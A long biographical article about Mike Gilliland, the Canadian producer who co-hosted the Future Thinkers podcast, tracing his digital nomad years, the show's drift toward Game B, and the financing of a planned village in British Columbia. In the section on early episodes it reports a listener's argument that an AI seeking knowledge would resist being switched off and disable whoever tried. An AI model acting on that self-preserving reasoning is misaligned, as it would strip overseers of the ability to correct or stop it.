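# Mike Gilliland: his career and his work with Future Thinkers

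## Multimedia work, digital nomad years and the start of the podcast

Mike Gilliland is a Canadian multimedia producer and entrepreneur. He and Euvie Ivanova started Future Thinkers, a podcast about technology, society and consciousness, and have hosted it together since the first episode. They also built courses and an online community around the show, and from 2020 they tried to build an experimental village in rural British Columbia.

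Most of the available information about Gilliland's earlier life comes from Gilliland himself, either on the show or in short biographies on its website. He is franker on the show than in the biographies, and the show is usually more reliable where the two differ.

### Recording school and early businesses

Gilliland grew up in Western Canada and later studied audio and video production at the Art Institute of Vancouver, according to the Future Thinkers "about" page. He does not seem to have finished. In episode nine of the podcast, from the second half of 2014, he said he had enrolled in recording arts because he loved music and wanted to become a recording engineer. He had assumed that if a school taught the subject, there must be jobs in it. About a year in, he decided there were not, because piracy had reduced what record labels would spend on musicians, and musicians were buying laptops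 and software to record themselves. He called recording engineering a "dinosaur job" and quit.

He did not name the school when he told that story, and the biography leaves out that he quit. The program in the biography is very probably the one he quit, since he said in a later episode that his education after high school was all in music and audio production. He did once take a two- or three-week course on entrepreneurship, which he found useless. He says he learned about business by reading and trying things.

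The biography also credits him with nearly 20 years in multimedia, about as long in online business, and "several companies". The same page mentions events of 2021, so if the figure dates from around then, he began in the early 2000s. It names no employers or companies from that time. He gave a less flattering account of starting out in episode eight of Future Thinkers, from July 2014. He recalled getting discouraged more times than he could count, dropping whatever he was building and starting again with something else, so some of the "several companies" were probably false starts. He said he had struggled most when he was pushing a product that he wanted to sell but nobody had asked for.

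### Leaving Vancouver

While living in Vancouver, Gilliland had a day job and a business on the side. He thought that because the city was so expensive, the demands of his job would never let the business grow. In a Future Thinkers episode on nomad life, recorded about six years into the hosts' travels, he said he found a way out in Tim Ferriss's *The 4-Hour Workweek*. He took from it the idea that you can free up time by choosing where you live, whom you hire and what work you accept. He went through the book repeatedly, in print and as an audiobook.

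By then he had met Ivanova, who had studied psychology and worked in media and online marketing. They set up a business designing websites and found a first client. Then they sold most of what they owned and, in 2012, flew to Thailand on one-way tickets with "very little money in the bank". Gilliland later said that getting to Thailand had been the largest goal he could think of at the time. When he arrived, he was struck by how easy it had been and concluded that he had been setting his goals too low.

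That made them digital nomads, people who earn a living online while moving between countries. Gilliland described nomads slightly more narrowly in episode eight, saying that most of those he met ran their own businesses and often moved somewhere new about every three months.

### How he earned a living abroad

At first, the two lived on income from websites. After a while they had what Gilliland called semi-stable, recurring income. He said a lot of it came from people they had met in Thailand, mostly other foreigners with businesses, but he did not say whether these people hired them or referred clients to them.

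Once their income was steady, they began to hire, automate and outsource. Gilliland said that in Vancouver he would have had to work 50 or 60 hours a week to get by. He spent much of the time he saved reading, which he called the main cause of the change in his thinking over those years. He also used the free time to work on the podcast. He said low living costs meant that neither host had to take a part-time job to keep the show going.

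The work shifted from websites towards video. In episode eight, Terry Lin, a guest who ran an online shop for men's accessories, described the hosts' work in passing as "media editing" and "multimedia stuff", which fits what the founders said elsewhere. In episode nine, Gilliland said that the purpose of the business was to inspire people by telling stories, and that he used this as a test when deciding on hires, firings and clients. By the start of 2015 the pair had a jewellery company among their clients and were relaunching a video production company.

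According to their website, they kept moving until 2020. Gilliland says he lived and worked in six countries after 2012, but doesn't list them. Thailand was the first. The hosts recorded episode eight in Ho Chi Minh City and later settled for a time in Bulgaria. In Future Thinkers' *Self Sovereignty with Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova*, Gilliland describes the two of them working online there and "burning all of those old scripts", meaning the expectations of family, culture and career that they had grown up with. He may have borrowed the image from Jon Myers, the other guest in episode eight, who had talked about burning old scripts in 2014. The Feedback Loop's *The FutureThinkers* (2019), an episode of Singularity University's podcast, also introduced them as "long-time digital nomads".

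Gilliland chose Bulgaria because the food was good, he could walk everywhere, and a dinner at a fancy restaurant cost about five dollars. Ivanova also cited the low tax rate. Gilliland expected countries to compete harder for people like them, and he thought Thailand had misjudged its own interests. While the two were living there, police raided a coworking space in Chiang Mai, a northern city popular with nomads, suspecting that the foreigners inside were working illegally and draining money from the economy. Gilliland argued that they brought money in, because most of them had no Thai customers and spent what they earned abroad on local rent, food and staff. This is in slight tension with his remark that much of his own income came from people he had met in Thailand, though those people presumably earned theirs abroad too. He did not estimate the size of the effect.

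Ivanova was readier than Gilliland to talk about the drawbacks. She said it could be lonely because the other foreigners were always leaving and the locals often had little in common with them. Gilliland answered that he got on easily with young people anywhere, because they had grown up with the same internet and knew the same jokes. But he thought North American cities boxed people into private houses with no shared spaces, and he called living in one of these cities among the most isolating things a person could do. Near the end of the episode he said of his old life, "There's no going back". By 2021 he was living in British Columbia again, but he kept his online income and later wanted the residents of his planned village to have one too.

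### Giant Supernova, Cutting Machinery and Plovdiv.Digital

Gilliland names three ventures from his nomad years in *Mike Gilliland*, an undated biography on the show's website. He gives his role in each and a one-line description of two.

Giant Supernova was a multimedia production agency, and Gilliland calls himself a designer there. He writes of it as "our" agency, so it was presumably a joint business with Ivanova. It may well be the company that the pair were relaunching at the start of 2015, though Ivanova called that company only "our video production company" when she mentioned the relaunch in the first minute of episode twelve of Future Thinkers. The agency's website was running by August 2017, when Future Thinkers (2017) thanked a sponsor, the Blockchain Development Company, with a link that went through Giant Supernova's domain. The agency therefore dates from 2017 at the latest,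 and perhaps from 2015 or before. It may have grown out of the web design business of 2012, but that is only a reasonable guess.

Cutting Machinery was a blog and an app about meditation and consciousness. Gilliland wrote for the blog and says he designed the app, but it is unclear who programmed it. He gives no launch date for either. The podcast covered similar subjects, and its first episode was partly about meditation.

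Gilliland says he co-founded Plovdiv.Digital, named after the Bulgarian city, but does not say what it did, who founded it with him or when. The Future Thinkers press page, *What people are saying*, lists a Bulgarian television interview with the show's two founders about digital nomads and foreign entrepreneurs in Plovdiv, and another with Capital.bg for an article on tech startups and nomads in the country. These interviews are the best clue to what Plovdiv.Digital did, and they suggest it may have served nomads and entrepreneurs. It probably dates from between July 2014, when the founders were in Vietnam, and around 2018, when they were in Bulgaria.

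Other early interviews on the press page were mostly about business. Gilliland and Ivanova appeared together on the Authority Factory podcast to discuss entrepreneurship and video marketing, on two episodes of Buck Inspire about entrepreneurship, on BizLabs about nomads and startups, and on Robot Overlordz about nomads and the future of work. People who discovered them through these programs would have seen them as two people with an online business who also had a podcast. The entries are undated, but they are probably from before March 2017, because the dated items on the list run from newest to oldest and these interviews appear below a conference talk from that month.

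### When the podcast began

The founders have given much the same account over the years of how the show started. They kept having long, odd conversations about the future, and in December 2013 they decided to record and publish them, hoping to attract like-minded people. The Future Thinkers home page, *What We're Up To*, also dates the start to the end of 2013 and describes it as a conversation "between just the two of us".

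Other accounts say the podcast started in 2014 or 2015, and its feed explains at least the 2014 date. Future Thinkers (2014) posted episode one on 11 February 2014 and episodes two, three and four within two hours of one another the next day, so the hosts had evidently been recording for a while and released a batch. That fits a decision in December, so the best reading is that Gilliland and Ivanova founded the show in December 2013 and first published it in February 2014.

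There is much less evidence that the podcast started in 2015. The hosts had already released eleven episodes before taking a break. When Future Thinkers (2015) posted the twelfth on 3 January 2015, Gilliland opened by saying that it had been "a long, long time". The next episode followed six days later. Someone who found the show during this second run could easily have mistaken it for the beginning.

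Ivanova explained that they had been silent because they were busy with big projects, naming the relaunch of the video company and the work for the jeweller. A year after its founding, the podcast was still something they did when client work allowed. The subject of the comeback episode also came from their work. It was about the future of marketing and how a company might win people over by telling honest stories about itself.

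In the notes to the first episode of Future Thinkers, the hosts addressed "futurology geeks", warned that this was not "a hard science podcast", and said they would later invite experts as guests. In the podcast's feed, the two hosts appear alone in the first six episodes, which cover topics such as virtual reality and why nobody has found extraterrestrial life. The first guest, Jesse Lawler, discussed transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, in episode seven. Interviews later became a large part of the show, and its subject moved from technology towards Game B, a proposed form of society meant to replace the present competitive one.

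It is mostly unclear who did what in producing the podcast. The founders describe themselves jointly as "co-hosts and producers" and do not divide up the work. Gilliland may have been the engineer, since he had trained in audio and spoke of "building this studio" as one of the things that nomad life had made possible, but neither founder says so. The one small piece of direct evidence about Ivanova's role is the written introduction to episode eight, which she wrote, since it uses the phrase "Mike and I".

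## How the podcast moved from technology to Game B

Future Thinkers ran from February 2014 to May 2021. Gilliland and Ivanova talked about artificial intelligence and living forever in the first episodes, and by the last ones they were raising money for a village. There was no single turning point, and several of the later interests appear early in the show's episode list, which is on the same web page as *Hard Lessons From The First Year at The Village*. The hosts usually wrote their episode notes as "we", so Gilliland's own opinions are clearest in the episodes that have transcripts.

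### Artificial intelligence, long life and aliens

In the notes to episode one, *Technology, Spirituality, and Artificial Intelligence*, Gilliland and Ivanova asked why people fear that AI will get out of control and whether it would really be violent. They were mostly reassuring, as they thought an AI would not share human fears and desires and might have no ego. They suggested that meditation could give some idea of how it would think. They also asked whether a superintelligence would behave more like the Terminator or the Buddha, and seem to have leaned towards the Buddha.

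A listener named Frank wrote a long objection under the post. He understood the hosts to mean that AI would be harmless because it would have no body or human emotions, and he replied that it would still have goals. An AI whose only goal was to gain knowledge could learn more if it kept running, so even without anger or fear it would have a reason to stay switched on and to disable anyone who might switch it off. This is a good objection, and in outline it is the standard argument for worrying about advanced AI. Neither host answered it in the comments.

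The same episode covered life extension, including research on animals that do not seem to age. Frank again disagreed with the hosts. By his account, they thought people turned down a longer life because they found life painful. He suspected that people were consoling themselves because they expected the technology to come too late for them or to cost too much.

Episode two was about creativity and the Singularity, a predicted point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow, and the hosts discussed whether humans would merge with AI. In episode three they went through explanations of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien life. Future Thinkers singled out other dimensions and virtual reality. Episode four was a review of *Her*, a film about a man in love with his operating system. In the notes, Future Thinkers asked whether AIs would have human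 values or be able to love, and whether they would all merge into one. In August 2016, IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, republished the text as *The Future of Human-Machine Relationships, HER Movie Review*.

### Psychedelics and blockchain

The show was getting political soon after it returned in January 2015. In the summary of episode 14, Future Thinkers wrote that more and more people were realizing that the entities governing the world "do not serve the majority". The next two guests were Zoltan Istvan, who was running for US president for his Transhumanist Party, and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain platform, where many computers keep a shared record that no one company owns. Buterin's episode was about using Ethereum to build a decentralized future.

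The podcast then ran episodes on consciousness and psychedelics, including "Psychedelics Changed My Life" and one about the hallucinogen DMT. Gilliland later spoke about DMT on another podcast. In *Euvie Ivanova and Mike Gilliland on Shadow Work, No Self, and Sovereignty*, Bates quotes him comparing the experience of being God to a state of "no self", or "just observation without identity". He said DMT had confirmed this for him.

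The show was open to fringe ideas. Its guests discussed synchronicity, shamanism and magic, and the summary of an episode with the parapsychologist Dean Radin refers to a "growing body of scientific evidence" for psychic phenomena, which most scientists would dispute. Gilliland was sometimes more cautious. In episode 64 he said he could never tell whether a retreat or an ayahuasca session would have a lasting effect unless he changed his habits afterwards. He thought meditating twice a day had probably done more for his clarity and ambition than anything else, though he said he had kept it up only a couple of times, for short periods.

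The best record of Gilliland's views on blockchain is the transcript of episode 33, Future Thinkers' *Blockchain*, with the Dutch enthusiast Vince Meens. The episode probably dates from between mid-2016 and October 2017. They recorded it in Plovdiv, just after a meetup where Gilliland had given a talk. One of his examples was a household with solar panels that sells spare electricity directly to its neighbours. A friend had objected that this sounded like more work than dealing with a power company. Gilliland answered that the system would be automatic, and that the real difference was that no monopolist would profit from it. He also thought too many people in the field had an engineer's perspective, and that nobody was translating it "into human language".

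Ivanova was more doubtful. She pointed out that people had expected the printing press, radio and the internet to liberate everyone, and wondered whether blockchain would also become corrupt once it was popular. Meens replied that earlier inventions had only improved communication, while blockchain would give humanity a shared memory and logic. That doesn't really answer her, since people could try to take control of a shared memory too.

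Gilliland said he loved the idea of an AI "second you" that would watch him all the time, know his goals and point out faults he could not see himself. In 2014 the hosts had talked about AI as an alien mind, but here he wanted it as a personal coach. Ivanova had brought up privacy earlier in the episode, but Gilliland did not seem worried about it.

He also described a plan for an incubator where small teams would quickly build and promote prototypes without "this money-making scheme behind all of it". Ivanova imagined people paying tiny sums to use its virtual reality equipment. The incubator may have been part of, or an early idea for, Plovdiv.Digital, the venture he co-founded in the city.

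The podcast began to cover governance as a subject of its own. Guests included the founder of Liberland, a self-declared state, and Pia Mancini, who wanted to update democracy for the internet. The hosts also spoke at the DGOV Council in Berlin, an event about new forms of governance. According to Future Thinkers, the event inspired an episode on what kind of collective system could accommodate people with very different values. This was probably episode 87, from early 2019 or a little before.

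### Existential risk

Daniel Schmachtenberger probably did more than any other guest to make the show gloomier. He appears in seven numbered episodes between 36 and 59. The early ones were about global systems and "neurohacking", the use of supplements, meditation and devices to improve the brain. Episode 46, about existential risk, followed on 16 October 2017 (Future Thinkers, 2017).

Schmachtenberger's argument, in the Future Thinkers transcript, starts with groups that can gain only if others lose. If one tribe takes up arms, its neighbours must do the same or risk destruction. Small groups band together against larger ones, and over time tribes become kingdoms, nations and trading blocs. Their weapons improve until a war would destroy whatever the winner hoped to gain. Competitors also do better if they hide information and mislead one another, so as the dangers grow, people understand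 them less. He concluded that humanity had to find arrangements in which nobody gains by harming anyone else, which he called "omni win/win", or face catastrophe.

AI was one of his examples of an accidental disaster. He warned that people might create a self-sustaining system that adapted faster than living things and was incompatible with them. His warning was much closer to Frank's objection than to the hosts' reassurances in 2014, and neither host challenged it at that point.

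Gilliland mostly asked questions. He opened by asking what the biggest risks were, and later asked what evidence there was that humanity was taking one path or the other. Schmachtenberger said the curves looked bad. When Schmachtenberger claimed that half the articles in leading medical journals are found to be wrong or misinterpreted within five years, Gilliland said, "That's unbelievable", but did not ask where the figure came from. Interviews like this are not enough evidence to attribute Schmachtenberger's theory to Gilliland.

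Schmachtenberger returned for episodes 57 to 59, after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data. In the transcript, he argues that majority voting tends to divide people because they vote on a proposal before anyone has worked out what everybody needs. For example, commuters may want a bridge in a place where others want to protect the owls. A vote makes one side lose, even if moving the bridge slightly would have satisfied both.

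Another regular guest, Jordan Greenhall (later Jordan Hall), had similar concerns. In episodes 47 and 48 he talked about global collapse, the loss of "sense making" (people's ability to work out what is going on), and the need for "sovereignty", a term the hosts adopted.

### Sovereignty and the shadow

On the show, sovereignty means a person's ability to perceive, think and choose for themselves. In episode 64, probably from 2018, Gilliland defined it as "the capacity to be the exclusive controller of your own mind" and life. In the Future Thinkers transcript, he traces his interest in it to childhood, when his brother and a friend rolled him up in a carpet for fun and he panicked. Later, people advised him to work on an oil rig. He attributed this advice to his school performance and his attendance of about 50 percent. He taught himself other things from books and the internet.

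He said the way to keep control of your mind was never to commit absolutely to any belief. He would ask "What is true? What is real?" about everything, including the microphone in his hand and the idea that he had to get a job. Ivanova mentioned an exercise from the writer Robert Anton Wilson, in which a liberal reads only conservative media for a month, and Gilliland said that kind of advice had always worked well for him.

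His remarks about politics in the same episode were less careful. He raised the idea of an AI-based voting or government system that would bypass elected representatives and give people a direct say. He almost immediately objected that direct democracy lets 51 percent of people bully the other 49, and he did not explain how AI would prevent that. "Democracy's actually terrible," he said. He could not remember where he had heard the argument, possibly from Schmachtenberger a few episodes earlier, though it predates both men. Gilliland then said he was no expert and dropped the subject.

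Gilliland's definition of sovereignty was about control and not being trapped. Ivanova added the ability to make sense of events and act accordingly, and the show later moved closer to her definition. In episode 97, *Sovereignty vs. Identity* (Future Thinkers, 5 June 2019), the hosts used Greenhall's framework, which divides sovereignty into perception, sense making and agency. Greenhall's version is more useful because it suggests what a person could practise. The hosts also tied sovereignty to loosening one's identity, the subject of an episode posted on 9 March (Future Thinkers, 2019).

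By then much of the show was about psychology. Episodes 73 to 80 covered masculine and feminine archetypes such as the Warrior and the Queen. Episode 96, *The Shadow in Personal and Collective Consciousness* (24 May 2019), was about Carl Jung's idea of the shadow, the parts of yourself that you can't or don't want to admit to. Shadow work means facing those parts and accepting them as your own. The hosts discussed meditation techniques and a method by Ken Wilber, a philosopher who was later a guest.

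They also argued that whole societies have a shadow, and that it pushes civilization towards self-destruction. This idea only loosely connected self-help to the existential risks Schmachtenberger discussed. Rivals can have good reasons to arm themselves even if they are all emotionally healthy, and Schmachtenberger had said that these problems were structural and that he was not blaming the people involved.

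Episodes 98 and 99 were an interview with John Vervaeke, who lectures on psychology and cognitive science at the University of Toronto. He discussed the "meaning crisis", the idea that people no longer feel at home in a scientific picture of the world and have few institutions left to teach them wisdom. Future Thinkers' *John Vervaeke Overcoming the Meaning Crisis* lists the "traps" of searching for meaning as a self-taught person among its topics. This topic was especially relevant to the show because Gilliland had presented teaching himself as his own way out.

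### Courses and membership

The hosts turned this material into A Course in Personal Evolution, with a first part on sovereignty and a second on the shadow. They had run the first round by May 2019, when they published an interview with a participant, Eric, who had finished both parts in eight weeks. The ideas for episode 97 of the podcast came from the course's weekly group calls.

On the sales page for Future Thinkers' *A Course In Personal Evolution Part 2*, the hosts describe a slower version of the course that takes three to five hours a week for about ten weeks per part. Part two has ten video lessons, most with a written exercise that students must finish before they can go on. The course came with a membership that also included private question sessions with past guests, unreleased podcast segments and priority access to future retreats. The hosts led a weekly one-hour video call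 for premium members. New members had 30 days to ask for a refund.

The page is aimed partly at people with "nihilistic depression" and compulsive behaviour. The hosts say that the "widespread epidemic of mental illness" in rich countries is directly related to suppressing parts of oneself, but they cite no research for this. As qualifications to teach, they give their reading, their interviews, long practice of meditation and having had many of these problems when they were younger. The testimonials are positive. Daniel Suett, for example, wrote that he had felt "extremely lost" and that the course helped him see where he was going. But the hosts chose which testimonials to print, so the testimonials are weak evidence of how well the course worked for most people.

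### Jim Rutt and Game B

Future Thinkers first covered Game B by name in episode 105, *Game B*, on 9 September 2019. The guest was Jim Rutt, a former technology executive and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Rutt calls the present form of Western civilization Game A and hopes Game B will replace it.

Rutt objects to Game A partly because, as he describes it in Team Human's *Jim Rutt "An Invitation to Game B"*, competition for status through possessions holds it together. He says that status in Game B would come from "conviviality". In episode 105 he called for a social system that respects the limits of the ecosystem and suits human nature. He described Game B as a "fifth attractor", an attractor being a state towards which a complex system tends to settle. He also discussed how one failure can set off others, and how to make water and electricity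 supplies more resilient in case the present system collapses first.

The hosts gave a fuller definition when Rutt returned for episode 133, published in December 2020 (Future Thinkers, 2020). In the episode notes, Future Thinkers described Game B as a "social operating system" that at least hundreds of millions of people could live in, not only an elite. It would organize itself without direction from the top, keep changing without becoming unstable, and aim for people and other living things to flourish.

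These are aims more than a design, and they leave open, for example, who would settle disputes and what would happen to people who cheated. Rutt's practical answer was to start small, with communities called ProtoBs that try the ideas out. He and the hosts discussed the minimum a ProtoB would need, why families with small children should be at its centre, and how it might fail, which Rutt thought people should plan for from the start.

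Gilliland's own opinion of Game B is harder to establish, because the notes to both interviews are about Rutt's ideas. He was interested enough to have Rutt back. But he and Ivanova were already planning a place of their own. In episode 104, just before Rutt's first appearance, they described a retreat centre where people could explore the ideas and practices from the show and the courses. Game B probably gave that plan a larger purpose.

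### Guests for a village

The pandemic made collapse seem less theoretical. The hosts recorded two discussions of COVID-19 around March 2020. The second, a livestream on 13 March, covered its knock-on effects on politics and the economy. Soon afterwards, the hosts seemed to be choosing guests as research for a building project.

In episode 124, James Ehrlich, the founder of Regen Villages, discussed the obstacles to building villages designed to restore the land around them. Richard Perkins talked about permaculture, a way of farming modelled on natural ecosystems, and Joe Brewer talked about regenerating the Earth. The hosts' own project was public by episode 129, which replayed an interview they had given about it on The Stoa, another online show. The later guests were therefore helping with a plan the hosts had already announced.

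Miriam Martineau's interview, episode 134, was probably the most directly useful. She and her husband had founded an intentional community in rural British Columbia, where members chose to live together around shared values, and had lived there from 1992 to 2002. She talked about attracting the right people early, dealing with bad actors and passing on a community's values to children. In episode 136, from a session streamed on 4 December 2020, Richard Bartlett answered questions about how groups can govern themselves. He had co-founded Loomio, a digital tool that came out of work on group self-governance.

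Gilliland and Ivanova were now also using the show to support the village project. In the Apple Podcasts listing for *Future Thinkers*, they asked listeners to help find a property, and they reserved the full interviews with Rutt and Martineau for paying members.

### Audience and the end of the feed

Bates gives the only download figure, 3.5 million since 2014. Bates is a friend of the hosts and presumably got the figure from them. Bates's article is undated, but it mentions an interview with Wilber that the show released after September 2019, so it is probably from late 2019 or later. If the show had about 115 episodes by then, the average would be roughly 30,000 downloads per episode. That would be a respectable audience for an independent podcast, though downloads don't measure the number of listeners.

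Future Thinkers says on its "about" page that Forbes and the BBC featured it among the best podcasts, and that it reached the iTunes Top 40 in the technology category. The Apple listing leaves out the category and adds the World Economic Forum. Neither page gives a title or date for the Forbes and BBC lists, so the claims rest on the show's word. There is better evidence that some episodes drew interest. Ivanova said that Schmachtenberger's episode on existential risk had brought a lot of positive feedback, and P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Solving The Generator Functions of Existential Risks*, a page on a wiki about peer-to-peer projects, summarized his later interviews. The hosts were also guests on another podcast, in Emerge's *Cultivating Human Sovereignty*. However, one Apple reviewer called the show "A podcast only Ayn Rand would love" and advised others to skip it.

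The last episode in the feed, number 138, returned to blockchain. In it, the hosts announced a sale of NFTs, unique digital tokens, to help pay for the village. Apple still listed the show under technology. A directory page for Future Thinkers' *The Shadow In Personal and Collective Consciousness*, saved in December 2024, dates the newest episode to 27 May 2021. The hosts kept publishing elsewhere and later released a video about the hard lessons of their first year at the village.

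## The first Smart Village plan in the Kootenays, 2020 to 2021

During 2020, Gilliland and Ivanova's idea of a retreat centre grew into a plan for a village. On 4 June, Future Thinkers (2020) began a series of episodes on village design with the James Ehrlich interview. By September the hosts had named the project the Future Thinkers Smart Village and had a property in mind in the Kootenays, a mountainous region in southeastern British Columbia.

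They presented the plan in two long interviews. The first was on The Stoa, hosted by their friend Peter Limberg. Future Thinkers posted a replay on 19 September, with show notes listing the main topics, including who could take part and how the village would handle rules and conflicts. The second was with Jim Rutt, the Game B advocate, on his podcast. The hour-long episode, The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 018* (2020), came out on 29 October. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018* is rough and unrevised, but it labels the speakers, so it is the best guide to which ideas were Gilliland's.

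Rutt plainly wanted the Smart Village to succeed, which gives his objections more weight. Gilliland and Ivanova had joined his incubator for ProtoB communities, and Rutt had asked his producers to rush the episode out in case it brought in investors. *A Journey to GameB*, an online course that shares its title with an article by Rutt and is evidently based on it, predicts that there will be many ProtoBs, each with its own formula, and that some will split, merge or fail. It predicts that the first will start in 2021 or 2022, and the Smart Village could have been one of them.

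### The property

Ivanova told Rutt that the property covered 107 acres of farmland and hills. It was in a river valley below a lake, and the founders later gave the location as Meadow Creek. The nearest supermarket was half an hour away and the nearest city, Nelson, an hour and a half. Ivanova said the founders had chosen somewhere remote because there would be fewer regulations. People had farmed the land organically since at least the 1990s, and Gilliland said about 60 percent of it was still a working farm. The owners also ran a timber-framing business, had put up two of the buildings, and planned to stay involved as partners.

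Gilliland most liked that much of the land had no zoning (local rules on what an owner may build and where). They would still need building permits, but he thought they could otherwise do mostly what they wanted. He suggested geodesic domes, shipping-container homes, houses made of cob (a mixture of clay and straw) and earthships, which are partly buried houses that often have walls made of old tires. Visitors could then try several kinds of low-energy home in one place.

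He was especially interested in hempcrete, a building material made from hemp. He said the region was among Canada's largest producers of hemp and cannabis, so the village could buy from neighbouring farms or grow its own. It would start by making bricks for its own experiments and might eventually supply the region. Gilliland called hempcrete carbon negative because the plant absorbs carbon as it grows. Whether it is depends on the mix, because the usual binder is lime, and making lime releases carbon dioxide. Rutt liked the idea and pointed out that hemp is easy to grow.

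Rutt was more worried about sewage. The hillside had flat benches where Gilliland wanted to put houses, and Rutt said that health departments often object to septic systems on that kind of ground. Ivanova replied that local builders were used to slopes, and Gilliland added that the owners had finished a building there in the last couple of years. Rutt warned that officials might accept the old septic tanks but demand more expensive systems for new houses.

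Since residents would work online, they also needed a good internet connection. The property had about 10 megabits per second, which is not much for 50 adults. Gilliland expected fibre within a year or so from a company in Kaslo, half an hour away, though he thought the village might have to pay for faster installation. His expectation was reasonable. He very probably meant the Kaslo infoNet Society, which the Government of British Columbia's *Kaslo* (2020) describes as a community-controlled non-profit, not a company, that was bringing fast connections to the town and the surrounding area.

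He was less realistic about cars. The founders had partnered with a local Tesla-sharing business, and Gilliland imagined that within a couple of years a resident might summon a self-driving car and work in it on the way to Nelson. Rutt did not trust the software on winding mountain roads with logging trucks. He said that the last fraction of a percent of driving situations was the hard part, and that Tesla's cameras would struggle in heavy snow or fog without lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Gilliland answered that he had already ridden around the area with the car driving itself and had felt safe apart from a few sketchy moments. Ivanova said she was less excited about the technology and that low-tech solutions were often more resilient. She wanted a plan that worked if people simply had to drive, as everyone else in the region did.

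### Living together

Ivanova wanted to start with no more than about 12 people and grow over several years to at most 50 adults. Newcomers would stay for a few months before anyone invited them to live there longer. Gilliland relayed a suggestion that a full year would be better, because people eventually show what they are really like and members should see one another in every season. Rutt, who had studied the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities, said that trial periods of three months to a year had worked fairly well there but open admission had been a catastrophe.

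Gilliland designed the housing as a set of "micro villages". Each bench on the hillside could hold perhaps seven to ten homes around a shared building with a kitchen and living room. One cluster would be highly communal, another moderately so, and a third would suit people who preferred to keep to themselves. Ivanova agreed, saying that in her reading on intentional communities she often came across the assumption that more sharing was better, but she did not believe it. This is one of the better ideas in the plan, since the founders could compare the clusters instead of guessing in advance how much company people wanted.

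He was much vaguer about government. He thought the rules would have to develop through trial and error, because the founders could not dictate them and expect people to follow them. The main one he could foresee was a meeting every week, or every couple of days, at which the whole group would plan its work and air any grievances. He wanted people to deal with conflicts openly as they came up. He also thought his and Ivanova's experience running large group video calls would help.

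That experience may not have carried over very well. A resident who has lent the village money and moved across the country cannot leave after a falling-out as easily as someone on a video call. Rutt said that a group of fewer than 20 could manage things around a lunch table but would need more structure once it grew larger. The kibbutzim had begun by deciding everything in general meetings and later handed matters such as sewer repairs to committees, which the meeting could overrule. Gilliland liked this approach, and Ivanova expected to add formal mechanisms as the village grew. But neither founder explained who would decide if a meeting could not agree. Legally, it would probably have been whoever controlled the company that owned the land.

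### Separate incomes

Gilliland wanted the first residents to have income from online work, because in his years as a digital nomad he had found that groups got along very well when everyone earned their own living. With their incomes already settled, the group could concentrate on how people got along. He compared it to dating, where two people who already know they are compatible only have to find out whether there is any chemistry. The village would earn money from short-term rentals, workshops, retreats and conferences, and shared businesses could come later.

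Rutt objected that this would limit the village to a fairly elite group who had worked out how to earn a living as nomads. Gilliland replied that there were far more such people than most would expect, and that a beginner with a good profile on a freelancing site could find steady work. He said he had lived that way for almost ten years, though he had left Vancouver only in 2012. Rutt's daughter had also done well as a freelancer, but on her father's advice she had set aside about 30 percent of her time for finding clients.

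Gilliland's reply only partly answers Rutt. Even a large number of digital nomads can still be unusual in their education, savings and freedom to move, and Game B is supposed to work for everyone. *A Journey to GameB* has the same difficulty, since it promises a life of dignity to all but advises people to pay off their debts before joining a ProtoB. Ivanova did more to open the plan to more people. She suggested that short-term visitors could work on the farm or in another venture in exchange for room and board, and said that many of the people already interested, such as an architect who wanted to design more sustainable homes, had ordinary businesses.

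Separate incomes would not have kept money out of the group entirely, because the founders were also asking future residents for loans.

### Ownership

Gilliland preferred joint ownership to dividing the property into lots, which he thought would be a pain. One possibility was for residents to own their houses and lease the ground underneath, as they usually do in a community land trust, where a separate body holds the land permanently. Rutt said a household typically leases a quarter of an acre for 99 years. But Gilliland said that setting up a trust before they owned any land would be so slow and expensive that they would miss their chance to buy. They had therefore registered an ordinary corporation, which Ivanova said they intended to replace with something more cooperative.

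Gilliland was most interested in putting ownership on a blockchain, with tokens representing each person's share of the property. This fits the enthusiasm he had shown on his podcast a few years earlier. A shared digital record could make it easy to see who owned what. He did not discuss whether the tokens would carry votes, or whether a resident who left could sell them to a stranger. Using a blockchain does not settle who may buy the tokens, which matters a good deal in a village that wants to choose its members carefully.

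### The loans

The founders wanted to raise C$2 million. Most of it would buy the property, and the rest would pay for new places to live. Ivanova said about a third would come from direct investors, whom Gilliland described as friends and family. The remainder would be loans, typically of $50,000 to $100,000 each. Gilliland said people had already pledged enough for the purchase, but he wanted more pledges than he needed because he did not expect everyone to follow through.

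The loans paid 3 percent a year. Interest would build up immediately, but the village would not have to pay anything for five years, and its first payments would then go towards interest. On a loan of $50,000, simple interest comes to $1,500 a year, or $7,500 after five years. With annual compounding, the five-year total would be about $7,964. The founders did not specify whether interest would compound. If two-thirds of the C$2 million came from loans, simple interest on them would be about C$40,000 a year, and the village would owe roughly C$200,000 in interest by the time repayments began.

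Lenders might also be able to trade part of what they were owed for a stay on the property, services such as events, or some form of ownership later. The founders called this loan forgiveness, which was their lawyer's term. Rutt told them to call it a swap, because "forgiveness" did not sound businesslike and forgiven debt can count as taxable income. For example, someone who had lent $100,000 might swap the debt for a building lot of the same value. Both founders preferred Rutt's term, but they had not yet decided how a swap for ownership would work.

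Rutt asked several times when the village would have to repay the loans. Ivanova thought it would take about ten years, and Gilliland confirmed that the contract contained no repayment date. Rutt said this was understandable for the founders, who had to manage their cash, but not very attractive to an investor. Gilliland replied that they could add a date and had tentatively agreed to negotiate with individual lenders, but had to leave it open for now. He hoped to make some payments within the first year, though he was not putting that in the contract. He also argued that investors who swapped their loans for equity could gain a lot, because he planned to copy the model around the region and the world.

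Rutt was right about this. Three percent is a low return on an open-ended loan to a new venture, and the gains from copying the village were very speculative when the first one did not exist. The terms made more sense for someone who wanted to live there. Gilliland said that everyone who had pledged money wanted to move in more or less immediately, so the founders now planned to build housing first, instead of starting with an event centre or a makerspace (a shared workshop) as they had intended.

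At $50,000 to $100,000 each, it would have taken about 13 to 27 lenders to provide two-thirds of C$2 million, but Ivanova wanted no more than about 12 residents at the start. Some lenders would have had to wait to move in, and the founders might have found it awkward to turn someone down after a trial stay if they owed that person $100,000. Nobody raised these problems in the interview.

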